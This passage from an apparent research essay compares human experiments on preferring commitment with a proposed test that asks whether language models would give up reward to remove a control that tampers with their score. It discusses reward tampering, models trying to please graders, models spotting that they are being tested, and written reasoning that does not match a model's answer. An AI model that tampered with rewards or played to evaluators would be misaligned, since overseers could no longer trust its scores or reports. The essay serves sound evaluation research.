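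Of the 120 participants, 43 (36 per cent) ranked the menu without the story first, the free choice second and the guaranteed story last, which is the ranking of a self-control type. When Toussaert counted a preference as strict only if the participant would pay for it, 28 (23 per cent) still had this ranking. Only 3 participants ranked the menus the way someone certain to give in would. About a third ranked the free choice first.

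People who expect to give in only sometimes can produce the same ranking as people who find resisting hard, but Toussaert's other questions help to tell the two groups apart. Only 1 of the 43 guessed that a similar person would read the story. Of the 27 who faced the free choice, 1 read it, compared with a quarter of the other participants who had the choice. Those who were curious about the story would pay about 20 cents on average to remove it, and those who weren't would pay about 7. People who thought they were more likely to read it did not pay more. This suggests they were paying to avoid the effort of resisting, although the numbers are small.

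Toussaert also found signs of that effort. Among people who couldn't read the story, 52 per cent answered all five prompts correctly, compared with 32 per cent of those who had the free choice. Some of this difference may be due to the rankings, which affected who got which menu. When Toussaert adjusted for this, the difference was only slightly smaller, but the evidence for a difference was weak.

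Roy-Chowdhury (2023), in *Temptation to Consume Information*, used a similar design with 662 adults in the United States. Participants could take a $4 bonus that might reduce a donation to charity, and a day or two later they might have a chance to pay to find out whether it had. They had to do a short, dull task to confirm each strict preference between menus of later options. Still, 49 per cent preferred not to find out and also preferred not to be asked. When Roy-Chowdhury asked such people anyway, only about 3 per cent looked. Those who were willing to pay more to avoid the question took longer to say no, which Roy-Chowdhury takes as a measure of how hard self-control was for them.

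Both experiments used mild temptations and short delays, so they provide little evidence about how common a preference for commitment is when the temptation is drugs or gambling. They do show that people can have this preference even when they almost never give in to temptation, and that experimenters can measure it.

### How to test a model

The closest tests of language models are versions of the marshmallow experiment, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait for a larger reward. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), a model must choose at each step between a small reward now and a larger one later. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) describes a similar test with several models. These tests can show how long a model waits, but they don't let it choose beforehand to have the small reward removed.

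Toussaert's design would need few changes to test a model. Suppose a model must check several hundred records in a sealed test environment, where a counter shows its score. The model can use a tampering control to set the counter to its maximum, but doing so leaves the remaining records unchecked. Before starting, the model ranks three menus: the job alone, the control alone, and the job with the control available. A random draw then decides which menu it gets, as in Toussaert's experiment.

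If the score doesn't matter to the model, the model will have no temptation to resist. Experimenters could make the score matter by using the same counter as the reward in earlier training on other jobs. They could also give some copies of the model experience of tampering and compare them with copies that have only read about it. Byrnes's account predicts that the experienced copies will be more strongly tempted.

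The experimenter could let the model remove the control in exchange for checking extra records without credit, much like the extra minutes in Toussaert's experiment. Making the model give up reward instead would be less informative, because the desire that draws it to tamper would also make it reluctant to give up reward. The experimenter should check that the extra work affects the model's choices at all, perhaps by offering a useful search tool in exchange for checking more records. A model that accepts this trade however many records it requires, or never accepts it, probably isn't weighing the extra work.

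Models have an advantage over people as subjects because an experimenter can run the same model many times from the same starting point. One copy can rank the menus while others, which have not seen the ranking question, face the open menu. This would also avoid the effect that Ozer and Nti found when they asked the same question twice in a conversation. In the earlier example, an agent that always resists and an agent that tampers 70 per cent of the time would both give up 7 for a lock. A handful of runs would usually tell them apart, because the second agent would get through five independent runs without tampering only about once in 400 tries (0.3⁵).

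A model may want the control removed for reasons other than temptation. The test would need variants to detect them.

| Other reason for wanting the control removed | Variant of the test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model might use the control by mistake | The control ends the job but doesn't raise the score | The model pays as much to remove it |
| Extra options take time to consider | The control does nothing | The model pays as much to remove it |
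| The instructions seem to forbid tampering | The instructions allow it | The model stops paying |
| The model expects approval for asking for a lock | Copies learn that graders prefer models to keep their options open | The model stops paying |

If a model will give up more to tamper as the reward from tampering rises, but no more than before for the other controls, that would be good evidence that reward is the cause.

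Instructions need care, because a short clarification ended the cheating in Ozer and Nti's study. *Instrumental Choices* (2026), a set of tests for whether models seek power or resources on the way to a goal, is a useful example. It states the task clearly, avoids hints in the prompt, and compares cases where a permitted action is useful with cases where it is useless. A tampering test could likewise allow the control in every case and vary only how much reward it gives. But permission might change the model's goal. If the model now ranks the control alone above the job alone, it no longer regards tampering as worse, so the control can't tempt it.

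The hardest motive to rule out is a learned tendency to seek approval. Developers train models to sound responsible, and asking for a lock sounds responsible. GPT-5.6 Sol's perfect record in the dilemmas shows that such statements may mean little. It would help to make the model give something up for its choice and to sometimes carry the choice out, but a model might give something up for approval too. Højmark and colleagues' method could separate the motives. One set of copies would learn from fictional documents that graders reward models for giving up options, and another that graders reward models for keeping them. The documents shouldn't mention tampering, so that they change only what the model expects for its choice of menu and not what it expects from the control. If the two sets of copies choose different menus, the model is at least partly trying to please the grader.

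A model that ranks the open menu and the job alone equally might be naive. To find out, the experimenter could ask one copy to predict what another copy will do with the open menu, as Toussaert asked people to guess about someone like themselves, and then compare the prediction with what the second copy does. If the model is naive, the first copy would predict honest work and the second would tamper.

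The length of a model's reasoning before it declines to tamper might measure effort, like the time Roy-Chowdhury's participants took to say no. But models may reason at length about any unusual control, so the length would have to be compared with that for the control that does nothing. A model's written reasoning also doesn't always match its answer, as when the small model argued for $14 today and then answered "later."

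The model may also realize that it is being tested. In some of Højmark and colleagues' transcripts, models treated a stated conflict between the grader and the user as a trap and chose what they thought the testers wanted. A model is less likely to suspect a test if it learns about graders through documents than if the prompt tells it, but a sufficiently capable model might notice that someone had altered its beliefs. An experimenter could reduce the risk further by making the lock one of several ordinary settings that the model chooses before a job, such as which tools to load.
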